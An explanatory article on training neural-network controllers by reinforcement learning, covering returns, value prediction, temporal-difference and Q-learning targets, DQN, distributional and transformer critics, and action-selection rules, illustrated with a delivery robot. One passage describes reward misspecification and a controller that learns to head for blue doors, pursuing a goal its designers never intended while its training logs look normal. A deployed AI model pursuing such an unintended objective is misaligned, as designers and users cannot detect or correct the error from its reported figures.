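# Neural-network controllers trained on the outcomes of their own actions

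## The control loop and the terms that describe it

A controller is the part of a system that decides what the system does next. When the controller is a neural network, engineers can train it on the outcomes of its own actions. The network acts, the training process scores what follows with a number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that it learns to choose actions with good outcomes. The system may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that writes text and operates software. Engineers use this method when they can recognise a good result but cannot write down or demonstrate the right action for every situation. The field that studies it is called reinforcement learning.

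### The loop

At each step the controller receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the controller, changes in response and returns the next observation and a reward, which is a single number that is often zero. Training uses the rewards to adjust the network's weights, and the controller then acts with the new weights. A rollout is one attempt at a task, recorded as a sequence of observations, actions and rewards.

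Engineers usually collect many rollouts before each change to the weights. When training ends, they usually freeze the weights. The network then continues to observe and act using what it learned in training, but it no longer receives rewards.

In imitation learning, a teacher supplies the correct action for each recorded situation, and the network learns to reproduce it. A controller trained on outcomes receives only the result of the action it took. A reward of 3 does not show whether another action would have earned 2 or 30. The controller therefore has to try different actions, which creates a conflict between repeating what has worked to collect reward and trying something else to find a better action. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, states that this conflict does not arise in learning from labelled examples. The chapter's reason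 for accepting the conflict is that examples both correct and representative of every situation are often impractical to obtain.

Delayed rewards add a second difficulty. A chess program may receive its only reward, +1 for a win, forty moves after the move that decided the game, and training has to identify which move deserves the credit. Many developers reduce both difficulties by starting with imitation. They first train a language model on human text, or a robot on human demonstrations, and then use outcomes to refine a network that already behaves sensibly.

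"Reinforcement learning" refers to a problem, a family of methods for solving it and the field that studies both. The problem is to choose actions that maximize reward over time in an environment the learner does not fully understand. A neural controller is one kind of solution. When there are few situations, a program can keep a table with one number for each action in each situation and update the numbers from experience. A table is useless for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ positions, because no program will ever visit more than a tiny fraction of them. A neural network helps because it applies what it learned in one position to similar positions it has never encountered.

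Evolutionary methods do not estimate values. They run a set of fixed policies, keep those that earned the most reward, vary them at random and repeat. This can work well when good policies are common or when there is plenty of time to search. It also has an advantage when the controller cannot sense the full state of its surroundings. Its weakness is that it uses only the total score of each attempt. If a policy wins a game, the method credits all of its responses, including those to positions that never came up.

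A designer who has an accurate model of the environment may not need trial and error. Barto, Sutton and Watkins explained in 1989 that dynamic programming can then solve the task by working backwards, computing the value of each situation from the values of the situations that may follow. Learning and planning also work well together. Many game programs use a trained network to judge positions while a search procedure looks ahead.

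### States, returns and values

The state, written s, is the information about the environment that the controller uses to choose an action at a given moment. The formulas below assume that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Real observations often leave some of this out. For example, a camera does not show what is behind the robot, and two situations that call for different actions can look the same.

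An action is written a and a reward r. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here t is the step number, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that designers choose. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 contributes 10 if it arrives on the next step, 9 one step later and 8.1 one step after that. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

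The choice of discount can affect what a controller learns. Suppose a designer gives a maze robot a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, and sets γ = 1. Every escape then has a return of exactly 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand, so once the robot escapes reliably, it has no incentive to escape faster. Either a discount below 1 or a reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze would give faster escapes a higher return.

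The return also has a simple recursive form, on which most methods for learning values rely:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

In words, the return from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on.

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. A policy may put all its probability on one action or spread it over several. Two further quantities measure how good a state or an action is under a given policy:

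V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The symbol E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that chance may bring, including the policy's own random choices. V(s) is thus the average return from state s when the controller follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the average return when the controller first takes action a, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy afterwards. Averaging the Q values over the policy's action probabilities gives V:

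V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

A state may bring no reward and still have a high value because rewarding states regularly follow it. The controller therefore has to base its decisions on value. Value is much harder to obtain than reward, because the controller receives rewards directly but has to estimate values from long runs of experience. A network that makes such estimates is a value predictor, or critic. Its outputs are written V and Q, like the true averages, but can differ a good deal from them.

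### A delivery robot at a junction

A delivery robot stands at a junction and has to reach a door that carries a radio beacon. It receives a reward of 10 on reaching the beacon and 0 at every other step, and γ is 0.9. The short corridor takes one step, but its floor is slippery: the robot falls 20% of the time, and the attempt then ends with 0. The long corridor takes three steps and never fails. The true values of the two actions are:

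Q(junction, short) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0

Q(junction, long) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 10 = 8.1

The long corridor is better by 0.1 points. The recursive form gives the same value for the long corridor by working backward from the end. With one step left, the value is 10. With two steps left, it is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the value of choosing the long corridor at the junction is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, compared with 8 for the short one. If the policy picks each corridor half the time, the junction is worth 8.05, so the long corridor has an advantage of +0.05 and the short one −0.05. If the policy always takes the long corridor, the junction is worth 8.1 and the short corridor has an advantage of −0.1.

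The ranking depends on the discount γ and the fall rate, either of which could easily have been different. The short corridor would come out ahead if γ were below about 0.894, or if the robot fell less than 19% of the time. The fall rate is a property of the floor, whereas the designers choose γ to set how much a delay matters.

The robot does not have the 20% figure used in this calculation. It can observe only single trips, and each trip down the short corridor earns either 10 or 0, rather than the expected average of 8. Over ten trips, there is a 38% chance that the robot falls at most once, which makes its average for the short corridor 9 or more and makes that corridor look clearly better when it is actually worse. After a hundred trips, the typical error of that average is still 0.4, four times the gap between the corridors, so a controller can rank its actions wrongly even if it receives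 the correct reward every time.

### Objective, reward and learned behaviour

What the robot is "for" can mean three different things. The intended objective is what the designers want, for example that parcels arrive undamaged at the right door without much delay. The reward is the number the training process computes, here 10 when a sensor registers the beacon. What the network has learned is stored in its weights and can be seen only through the values it predicts and the actions it picks.

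Suppose the network predicts a return of 9.5 for the short corridor, but the robot collects 8.0 on average when it goes that way. The prediction is wrong even though the reward is sound, and comparing predicted values with the returns that follow will reveal the error.

Suppose someone has hung the beacon beside the loading ramp. The predictions may be perfect and the returns will be high, but the parcels will pile up at the ramp. Further training only makes the robot better at reaching the ramp. People have to look at the deliveries to notice the fault, because every figure in the training log is as it should be.

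If the door with the beacon was also the only blue door in the training building, the network may have learned to head for blue doors. During training, this earns full reward and delivers every parcel, so you can't detect it from the log or the deliveries. It becomes visible in a new building where the beacon hangs on a grey door and the robot travels competently to a blue one.

Textbook language can hide this last possibility. *Introduction* states that the reward signal defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem, and that the agent's sole objective is to maximise reward over the long run. That is a fair description of the problem the designers set, but a trained network is only one attempt at solving it, and may steer towards something else once its weights are frozen.

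Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described one of the first learning programs. It scored board positions with a weighted sum of features and adjusted most of the weights as it played. Samuel fixed the term for piece advantage by hand because it defined the program's task. He observed that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only improve its give-away game, so the learning procedure would still work but would train the program for the wrong task.

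Samuel also saw a weakness in how the program checked itself. The program adjusted its score for the current position to be closer to its score for a position some moves later. Samuel acknowledged in a footnote that this involved a logical fallacy, because a score that only counted the squares on the board would always match the later score but have nothing to do with good play. The fixed piece term prevented this. In reinforcement learning, the reward prevents it, because the reward is the only part of the training that comes from outside the network's own predictions.

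### Origins

Samuel considered training a randomly connected neural network by reward and punishment, but judged it a long way from practical and instead chose a structure built for one game. A learning copy of the program, Alpha, played against a fixed copy, Beta, which received Alpha's weights when Alpha won. After 28 games, observers described the program as "a better-than-average player". Sutton later called it the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference method, which learns from the difference between successive predictions.

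*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes two neuron-like units that learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The only training signal was a failure signal, sent when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. One unit, the actor, chose the pushes. The other, the critic, learned to turn the rare failure signal into moment-to-moment evaluations. *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller* (Jervis and Fallside, 1992) applies the method to a physical pole and remarks that the controller balances as a by-product of avoiding a cost signal.

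In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro combined temporal-difference learning with a multi-layer neural network in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that reached the level of the best human players. The deep Q-network (DQN), published by DeepMind researchers in 2015, estimated Q for each joystick action in Atari games directly from screen pixels. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents DQN as a training system as much as an architecture, because its stability depended on a memory of past transitions and a slowly changing copy of the network.

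The same loop now trains much larger networks. Robot policies such as Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 improve on human demonstrations by learning from their own successes and failures. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The reward comes from a grader, which may be a model fitted to people's preferences or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO then use the reward to update the network's weights.

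## Turning outcomes into training targets

Training improves a value predictor by comparing its output for a state with a better figure for the same state, the target. In the delivery robot's long corridor, the only reward arrives at the door. Training has to work out from that single reward what the network should have predicted at the junction, three steps earlier. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The main methods differ in how they compute the target, but they share the same correction:

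V(s) ← V(s) + α [target − V(s)]

The learning rate α is the share of the gap between the prediction and the target that one update closes. With α = 0.5, a prediction of 4 and a target of 10 give a new prediction of 7.

### Full returns and one-step targets

The simplest target is the return that the robot actually collected. Training waits until the attempt ends and uses the return that followed each state as that state's target. This is the Monte Carlo method:

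target = Gₜ

Temporal-difference (TD) learning keeps the first reward and replaces everything after it with the network's own prediction for the next state:

target = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁)

This is the recursive form of the return, with the estimate V(sₜ₊₁) in place of Gₜ₊₁. Training a prediction towards a target that contains another prediction is known as bootstrapping. The gap between the target and the current prediction is the TD error:

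δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the long corridor has two bends between the junction and the door. The robot's three steps earn 0, 0 and 10. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 8.1 at the junction, 9 at the first bend and 10 at the second. All predictions start at 0, α is 0.5, and training updates the predictions for the three places in the order the robot visited them.

| Target | After trip | Junction | First bend | Second bend |
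|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| One-step TD | 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| One-step TD | 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Full return | 1 | 4.05 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Full return | 2 | 6.08 | 6.75 | 7.5 |
| Full return | 3 | 7.09 | 7.88 | 8.75 |

With full returns, the junction's target is 8.1 on every trip, and its prediction moves halfway to that target each time. With TD, the first trip changes only the second bend's prediction, because the other two targets each combine a reward of 0 with a prediction of 0. On trip 2, the first bend's target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which moves its prediction to 2.25. The junction gets its first nonzero target on trip 3, when 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.03 moves its prediction to 1.01. TD takes five trips to bring the junction's prediction to 4.05, which full returns reach after one.

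Part of this delay comes from the order of the updates. If training goes through the first trip backwards, starting at the second bend, that trip alone moves the predictions to 5, 2.25 and 1.01.

### What TD gains in exchange

Full returns work better in the long corridor because nothing in it is random. Suppose instead that the robot always takes the short corridor, where it falls 20% of the time. Its prediction for the junction has settled at the correct value of 8. The robot now starts for the first time from a storeroom one step before the junction. The storeroom's true value is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

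With full returns, the first trip from the storeroom gives a target with a standard deviation of 3.6: 9 if the robot arrives and 0 if it falls. The TD target is 7.2 either way. It uses what the network learned about the junction from all the earlier trips, whereas the full return reflects only this trip.

The benefit depends on the junction's prediction being right. If that prediction were 5, the TD target for the storeroom would be 4.5 on every trip and would stay too low until the junction's prediction improved. Full returns are noisier than TD targets, but they are correct on average for the policy that produced them, whereas TD targets inherit errors from the predictions for later states. *Generative Value Classifier* (Swerdlow, Dong and Finn, 2026) describes the same trade-off and adds that full returns cannot combine information from different rollouts. TD does so in the storeroom example,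 where it joins a new first step to old experience of the corridor.

TD can also update the network while an attempt is still running, which matters for a cooling system that runs all year, where an attempt never ends. Each update needs only one transition (a recorded state, action, reward and next state), and training can store and reuse transitions.

Engineers still use both full returns and bootstrapped targets. Physical Intelligence trained value networks on full returns in 2025. *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses bootstrapping in its robot-control experiments on the grounds that it tends to work better, although it is often less stable.

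### Mixtures and the Q-learning target

An n-step target uses n observed rewards before it turns to a prediction:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

The n-step target is the TD target when n = 1 and the full return when n is at least the number of steps left. In the long corridor, two-step targets give predictions at the junction of 0, 2.03 and 4.05 after the first three trips, between the figures for the other two methods. With a larger n, a reward affects the predictions for earlier steps sooner, but the target depends on more chance events.

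Instead of choosing one n, training can average over all of them. A parameter λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 sets the weights:

Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ)(Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …)

When the attempt ends, the full return gets all the remaining weight. With λ = 0.5, the junction's one-step, two-step and full targets get weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. On the first trip these targets are 0, 0 and 8.1, so the mixture is 2.03 and the prediction rises to 1.01. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD, and 1 gives full returns.

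The targets so far estimate how well the robot does under the policy that it followed. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates how well it could do if it chose the best available action from the next state onwards:

target = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. Suppose the robot has learned that the long corridor is worth 8.1 at the junction and the short one 8.0. It reaches the junction, tries the short corridor to explore, and falls. The Q-learning target for the step from the storeroom to the junction is still 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, because the robot could have taken the long corridor. The fall lowers only the prediction for the short corridor.

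A Q-learning target therefore does not depend on what the robot did next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this lets the method learn from stored experience, demonstrations and random exploration. However, the "best" action is only the best according to the current predictions, and taking the maximum tends to select predictions that are too high.

Multi-step targets allow less of this freedom. A two-step target for the storeroom would include the fall, even though the robot would now choose differently at the junction. Multi-step targets computed from older data contain more of these outdated choices.

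### What changes with a neural network

In a table, changing the entry for one state leaves the others alone. A neural network computes every prediction from the same weights, written θ, and training adjusts these to reduce the squared TD error:

L(θ) = [r + γV(s′;θ) − V(s;θ)]²

The optimiser treats the target as a constant and changes only the prediction V(s;θ) to match it. If it could adjust both, it could reduce the error by moving the later prediction towards the earlier one, even though the later one is closer to the reward.

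The target still changes between updates, because the next update computes it with the new weights. In TD learning, the target for the junction therefore changes even if the robot has collected no new experience, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the label for a photograph of a cat stays the same throughout training.

Shared weights also spread each correction to other states. If the two bends look alike on camera, raising the prediction for the second bend also raises it for the first, which raises the junction's target. This generalisation makes networks useful, but it can also spread errors. According to Bista, a common pitfall in the field is to assume that neural networks will converge because table-based methods do. In some settings, the networks' predictions grow without limit.

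A small experiment separates the difficulty of the targets from the difficulty of the task. In *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict values in a chain of 15 states with a reward at the right-hand end. They compared ordinary training, which can change every weight, with a restricted version that allows only low-rank changes to the hidden layers. Ordinary training gave the smallest final error when the targets were the true values. When the targets were bootstrapped, the restricted version did better, and the tightest restriction did best.

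The flexibility that helped the network fit correct targets thus made its predictions worse when the targets came from its own output. But the two versions also used different data. The true-value version sampled all states and actions evenly, while the bootstrapped version learned from 500 transitions that a random policy had produced. The result shows the combined effect of bootstrapping and unrepresentative data, which also occur together in most practical systems.

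### Replay buffers and target networks

DeepMind's DQN made Q-learning work with a large network by controlling where the training data came from and how quickly the training targets changed. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the network had three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in images, and received four consecutive frames at a time so it could detect motion. DeepMind applied the method to 49 Atari games.

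DQN keeps recent transitions in a replay buffer, an idea the survey credits to Lin (1992). It also keeps a second copy of the network, the target network, whose weights stay frozen for long periods. Training repeats these steps:

1. The controller usually takes the action with the highest predicted value and occasionally a random one.
2. The program stores the transition in the buffer, with a marker that shows whether the attempt ended there. A typical buffer holds about a million transitions.
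3. The program draws a small random batch of transitions from the buffer.
4. For each one, the target network supplies the future value in the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′). If the attempt ended at that step, the target is r alone.
5. The optimiser adjusts the main network to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and the targets.
6. After a fixed number of steps, often about 10,000, the program copies the main network's weights into the target network.

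Random draws keep the network from training on a long run of similar transitions. Without them, a robot that spends ten minutes in one corridor would train its network only on that corridor during that time, which could make its predictions for the rest of the building worse. The buffer also lets the network train on each transition many times. In the corridor example, replaying the first trip would move the reward back to the junction without a second trip.

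The target network turns the problem into a series of ordinary regression problems, each with fixed targets, but this slows the spread of information. If the target network predicts 0 everywhere, only the prediction at the second bend can reflect the reward before the next copy. The prediction at the first bend can reflect it after that copy, and the prediction at the junction after the following one.

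Many newer systems update the target network a little at every step instead:

θ̄ ← (1 − τ)θ̄ + τθ

Here θ̄ stands for the target network's weights and τ (tau) for a small fraction. Zhuang and colleagues used τ = 0.02 in their chain experiment. At that rate, if the main network stopped changing, 100 updates would close about 87% of the gap between the two networks' weights.

### How late rewards shape earlier features

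In the corridor example, an unfinished prediction at the second bend could already start training the prediction at the first. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, proved that something similar happens in neural networks, for a family of tasks they constructed. Each task has H stages, and only the last stage gives a reward that depends on the action. The size of that reward depends on a quadratic feature of the observation, which the network has to learn. Training takes one gradient step and then copies the whole network into the target network.

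In a task with H stages, the last stage learns from the reward on the first update. Each earlier stage h gets its first useful target on update H − h + 1, once stage h + 1 has learned something. With three stages, the first stage starts learning on update 3, just as the junction did on trip 3. Stages keep improving together once they have started learning, so training does not have to perfect one stage before moving on to the next.

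The maximum in the Q-learning target is essential here because the data come from random actions. Under a random policy, every action before the last stage has the same value, so a method that evaluated this policy would learn no preference among those actions. The maximum represents the reward the controller could get by choosing well later, which depends on the earlier action.

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of using TD to train the hidden layer, which computes the network's features, as well as the output layer. On the first useful update, training both produced a response to the quadratic feature 2(d + 1) times as large as training the output layer alone, where d is the number of dimensions in the observation. With ten dimensions, the factor is 22. A network can therefore learn from bootstrapped targets which properties of its observations matter, even while those targets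 are still inaccurate.

The number of updates needed grows roughly with H × d. The proof guarantees that the predicted differences between actions are accurate, which is enough for choosing among them, but the overall level of the predictions may be off. The proof also uses a separate network for each stage, so an update for one stage cannot directly change another stage's predictions. This removes a main source of trouble in networks like DQN.

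### Predicting a distribution over returns

A value predictor normally outputs one number, and training minimises its squared error. The alternative is to divide the range of possible returns into bins and have the network give each bin a probability. The predicted value is then the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities:

Q(s,a) = Σᵢ p̂ᵢ(s,a) zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the return at the centre of bin i and p̂ᵢ is the probability the network assigns to it. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classification, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the target probabilities pᵢ:

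L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log p̂ᵢ

A target such as 8.1 is a single number, so training first has to convert it into probabilities over the bins. With bins at every integer from 0 to 10, a "two-hot" target puts probability 0.9 on bin 8 and 0.1 on bin 9, which gives an average of 8.1. HL-Gauss instead spreads the probability in a bell curve around 8.1, over about six bins in its usual setting. An older method, C51, takes the distribution that the target network predicts for the next state, scales it by γ, shifts it by the reward and fits the result back onto the bins.

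*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) compared these methods with squared error on games and robot tasks. On 60 Atari games, DQN scored highest with HL-Gauss. C51 also beat squared error, but two-hot targets did worse than squared error, so switching to classification does not by itself guarantee a higher score.

The gains were often larger in bigger networks. HL-Gauss scored about 30% higher on Atari in networks with several parallel expert modules, and 1.8 to 2.1 times as high when one network had to learn many games or many variants of a game. It improved results on the word game Wordle by 40%. In simulated robot manipulation, a 60-million-parameter network trained on 500,000 recorded attempts reached 67% higher peak performance with HL-Gauss. On variants of the game *Asteroids*, results with squared error got much worse as the networks grew, while results with HL-Gauss continued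 to improve slightly.

To find the cause, Farebrother and colleagues tested whether predicting probabilities over a fixed range of bins stabilises training by itself, since it limits the predictions and their gradients. They kept the bins but trained the resulting average with squared error, and found no benefit. Modelling the distribution of returns, as C51 does, was not the explanation either, because HL-Gauss beat C51 without modelling how returns vary.

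When the researchers added random noise to the recorded rewards, HL-Gauss lost performance more slowly than squared error. Their standard Atari setup repeats the previous action 25% of the time, regardless of what the controller chooses. When they removed this randomness, HL-Gauss lost its advantage. They also attribute part of the gain to HL-Gauss fitting moving targets better.

The robot's return in the short corridor is noisy, either 10 for a success or 0 for a fall. If a network predicts the return as a single number, training with squared error pulls that number up after each success and down after each fall. A network with bins can learn to put 80% on 10 and 20% on 0. The average is 8 in both cases, but the network with bins can represent the two outcomes separately, so they don't pull a single output in opposite directions.

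### Larger value networks

Larger language models usually perform better if they are trained on enough data, but value networks often get worse as they grow. Dong and colleagues note that networks for robot-control tasks typically have only about a million parameters. They traced the drop in performance in one architecture to its attention mechanism.

The architecture is the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It splits its input into pieces called tokens, and at each layer every token draws information from the others according to a set of attention weights that add up to 1. Here each number in the robot's state and action is a token, and one extra token gathers information for the value prediction. The entropy of the attention weights measures how evenly they spread:

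H = −Σⱼ Aⱼ log Aⱼ

Here Aⱼ is the weight on token j. For four tokens, the entropy is 1.39 when the weights are equal and 0 when one token has all the weight.

As Dong and colleagues enlarged the transformer from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters, its attention concentrated on a few tokens, and small changes in an action caused sudden jumps in its predicted value. In one set of tasks, the success rate fell from 46% to 6%.

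Transformer Q-Learning (TQL) addresses this by adding a term to the loss that rewards higher entropy. In each layer, a learned coefficient controls the term's strength, rising when the entropy is below a chosen target and falling when it is above. The token that gathers the value prediction has its own coefficient. TQL's performance rose by 43% from the smallest to the largest network, while the performance of earlier methods fell by 10.6% on average over the same range.

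Removing the entropy term from the 26-million-parameter network sharply reduced performance, which makes it less likely that low entropy was only a symptom of unstable training. A fixed reward for high entropy did much worse than steering entropy towards a target, so the network needs attention that is neither collapsed nor completely even. Across 25 simulated manipulation and puzzle tasks, TQL succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 34% for the next-best method. The comparison used three training runs per task and only pre-recorded data.

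TQL reached these results with ordinary squared error, which suggests that a classification loss is not the only route to larger value networks. A classification loss does not solve the whole problem either. Zhuang and colleagues started from two strong designs, SimbaV2 and BRC, that already predict probabilities over return bins. They then applied the restriction from their chain experiment, in which each large weight matrix W₀ keeps its random starting values and training changes only an added product of two thin matrices:

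W = W₀ + BA

On simulated walking and robotics tasks, this gave higher average returns than training all the weights. It also outperformed randomly removing most of the weights to leave a similar number to train. Training all the weights for the first quarter or half of the run before applying the restriction gave no reliable benefit, which suggests that the restriction matters from the start.

Zhuang and colleagues also measured the TD error on transitions kept out of training. On a simulated running dog, the restricted network had both the lowest error and the highest return. On a walking task for a humanoid robot, it had the highest return but not the lowest error. A low TD error means that predictions agree with one another and with the rewards in the data, but it does not guarantee that the controller will act well.

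### Learning from the actions as well as the returns

Each update in the methods above trains the network on a return or a distribution over returns. Swerdlow and colleagues argue that this leaves useful information unused, because each transition also records an action. Their method, the Generative Value Classifier (GVC), trains one model to estimate how likely an action is given the state and the return, p(a|s,z), and another to estimate how likely each return is in that state, p(z|s). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each return for a particular action:

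p(z|s,a) ∝ p(a|s,z) p(z|s)

Suppose the delivery robot has taken each corridor half the time. Its returns at the junction were 0 on 10% of trips, 8.1 on 50% and 10 on 40%. Every 0 and every 10 came from the short corridor, and none of the 8.1s did. Multiplying each return's frequency by the fraction of those trips that used the short corridor gives 0.1, 0 and 0.4, which become 20%, 0% and 80% after scaling to add up to 1. The average return for the short corridor is then 8, the correct value.

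For a robot arm with continuous movements, GVC estimates the likelihood of an action with a generative model similar to those that produce images. Because this estimate is approximate, training adds a squared-error term that penalizes the difference between the resulting Q value and the usual TD target.

GVC's largest gain came on a simulated task in which an arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench from it. GVC succeeded about 85% of the time within 500,000 steps, while a method with the same training recipe but a conventional critic reached about 50% after a million steps. Removing the action-prediction loss cut GVC's success to 45–50%. When the researchers kept that loss but broke the link between actions and returns, success was about 70%. Roughly half the benefit therefore came from learning to predict actions, and the rest from connecting them to returns.

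On six tasks where training started from recorded data and continued with new experience, GVC's average success rate rose from 67.1% to 98.9%. The most similar method, which differed only in its critic, finished at 88.7%. With recorded data alone, GVC did better on the sparse-reward scene tasks (98% versus 86%), but the two methods scored nearly the same on a task with two cubes. In principle, GVC needs more computation per prediction, although Swerdlow and colleagues report that its computation is comparable to that of other methods that model the distribution of returns.

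Long chains of actions remain difficult for all of these methods. On the two largest puzzles in the recorded-data comparison, GVC solved the first of five tasks 92% of the time in one puzzle and 48% in the other. None of the twelve methods solved any of the other four tasks in either puzzle more than 2% of the time.

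## Choosing an action from predicted values

A controller needs a rule for turning predicted values into an action. With only a few possible actions, the program can compute the predicted value Q(s,a) for each one and compare them. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the program has to search for a good movement or use a second network that proposes one. Game programs also apply the predictor to positions several moves ahead.

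### Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax choice

Suppose the delivery robot's network has learned the true values at the junction, 8.0 for the short corridor and 8.1 for the long one. The greedy rule picks the action with the highest predicted value, so the robot takes the long corridor every time.

The ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule picks the action with the highest predicted value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among all the actions. DQN uses this rule during training. With ε = 0.1, the robot picks at random on 10% of its visits. Half of those random picks are the long corridor, so the robot takes the long corridor 95% of the time.

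The softmax rule gives every action a probability that rises with its predicted value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/T)

The sum runs over all available actions b. The lower the temperature T, the more strongly the rule favours actions with higher predicted values. The robot takes the long corridor 52.5% of the time at T = 1 and 73% of the time at T = 0.1. As T approaches 0, the rule becomes greedy.

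Exploring at random reduces return somewhat, and the two random rules differ in how often they choose actions with low predicted values. If the junction also had a staircase with a predicted value of 0, the robot would drive down it on 3.3% of its visits with ε = 0.1, because the random picks ignore the predictions. With softmax at temperature 1, it would do so about once in 6,300 visits.

In all three rules, only the differences between predictions matter. Predictions of 108.0 and 108.1 are far too high, but they produce the same behaviour as the correct values. If the network instead predicts 8.2 and 8.1, it is nearly right, but a greedy robot will take the wrong corridor every time. A network with a small average error can therefore still choose badly if that error is larger than the difference between the actions' values.

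Only softmax depends on the size of the difference between predicted values. If the designers multiply every reward by 10, the gap between the corridors' predicted values grows to 1, and softmax at temperature 1 picks the long corridor 73% of the time. The other two rules behave as before.

### Sampling continuous actions

In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained robots to pick objects out of a bin. Each action specified how far the gripper should move in each of three dimensions, how far it should turn, whether it should open or close, and whether the attempt should end. Dividing just the turn and the three movement dimensions into ten levels each would give 10,000 combinations to score at every step.

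QT-Opt instead searches with the cross-entropy method:

1. The program draws 64 candidate actions at random, and the critic scores each one.
2. The program keeps the best six and fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to them.
3. It draws 64 new candidates from that Gaussian and scores them too.
4. The robot carries out the best action the search has found, takes a new picture and starts again.

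Each choice thus takes 128 evaluations of the critic. During training, the same search supplies the maximum in the Q-learning target.

The method uses only the candidates' scores, so the predicted values can have any shape. In grasping they have many peaks, because moving towards an object scores higher than moving into the gap between two objects. These peaks can still mislead the search, because if the best six candidates lie over two objects, the centre of the Gaussian falls in the gap. The Gaussian is then wide enough that the second round still tests positions near both objects, but a search with more dimensions would need far more samples to do this.

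Seven robots collected 580,000 grasps. The controller trained on this recorded data succeeded in 87% of grasps on new objects, and training on another 28,000 grasps made with the current controller raised that to 96%. The reward was 1 for a successful lift, with a small penalty for each step. Because the critic estimated the success of the whole attempt and the robot chose again at every step, the controller learned to regrasp slipping objects and to follow a ball that rolled away. In one case, it knocked over a ketchup bottle to make the bottle easier to pick up.

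### Training an actor on the critic's gradient

The search can also take place during training, so that the robot does not have to repeat it at every step. An actor network, written μ(s;φ) with weights φ, takes the state and outputs one action. Training improves it as follows:

1. The actor proposes an action a for a recorded state.
2. The critic predicts Q(s,a), and the program computes the gradient ∇ₐQ, which shows how the prediction would change if each number in the action changed slightly.
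3. The program carries this gradient back into the actor and adjusts φ so that the next proposal for this state moves in the direction of higher predicted value.

In symbols, the update follows the chain rule:

∇_φ Q(s, μ(s;φ)) = (∂μ/∂φ)ᵀ ∇ₐQ(s,a), at a = μ(s;φ)

Suppose the delivery robot chooses its speed v in metres per second, and the critic's prediction is 8 − 2(v − 1.5)². At a speed of 1, the slope is 2. If each update moves the speed by a tenth of the slope, the actor's proposal goes from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.32, and the predicted value rises from 7.5 to 7.82 and then to 7.94. After training, the actor computes the speed in a single pass.

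A gradient gives only local information, so an actor that starts near a low peak in predicted value may climb it and miss a higher one. The critic usually keeps learning at the same time, so the predictions the actor is trained to maximize keep changing. Kalashnikov and colleagues avoided a separate actor because they considered such training notoriously unstable. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for keeping the critic out of policy training.

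The difficulty is greater for flow policies, which many recent robots use. A flow policy starts from random noise and, in several small steps, turns it into a sequence of movements. This lets it represent several distinct ways of doing a task, but a critic's gradient has to pass back through every step. *VaLoP* (2026) lists some ways to avoid this, such as matching the policy directly to the critic's gradient or learning which starting noise to feed to a frozen policy.

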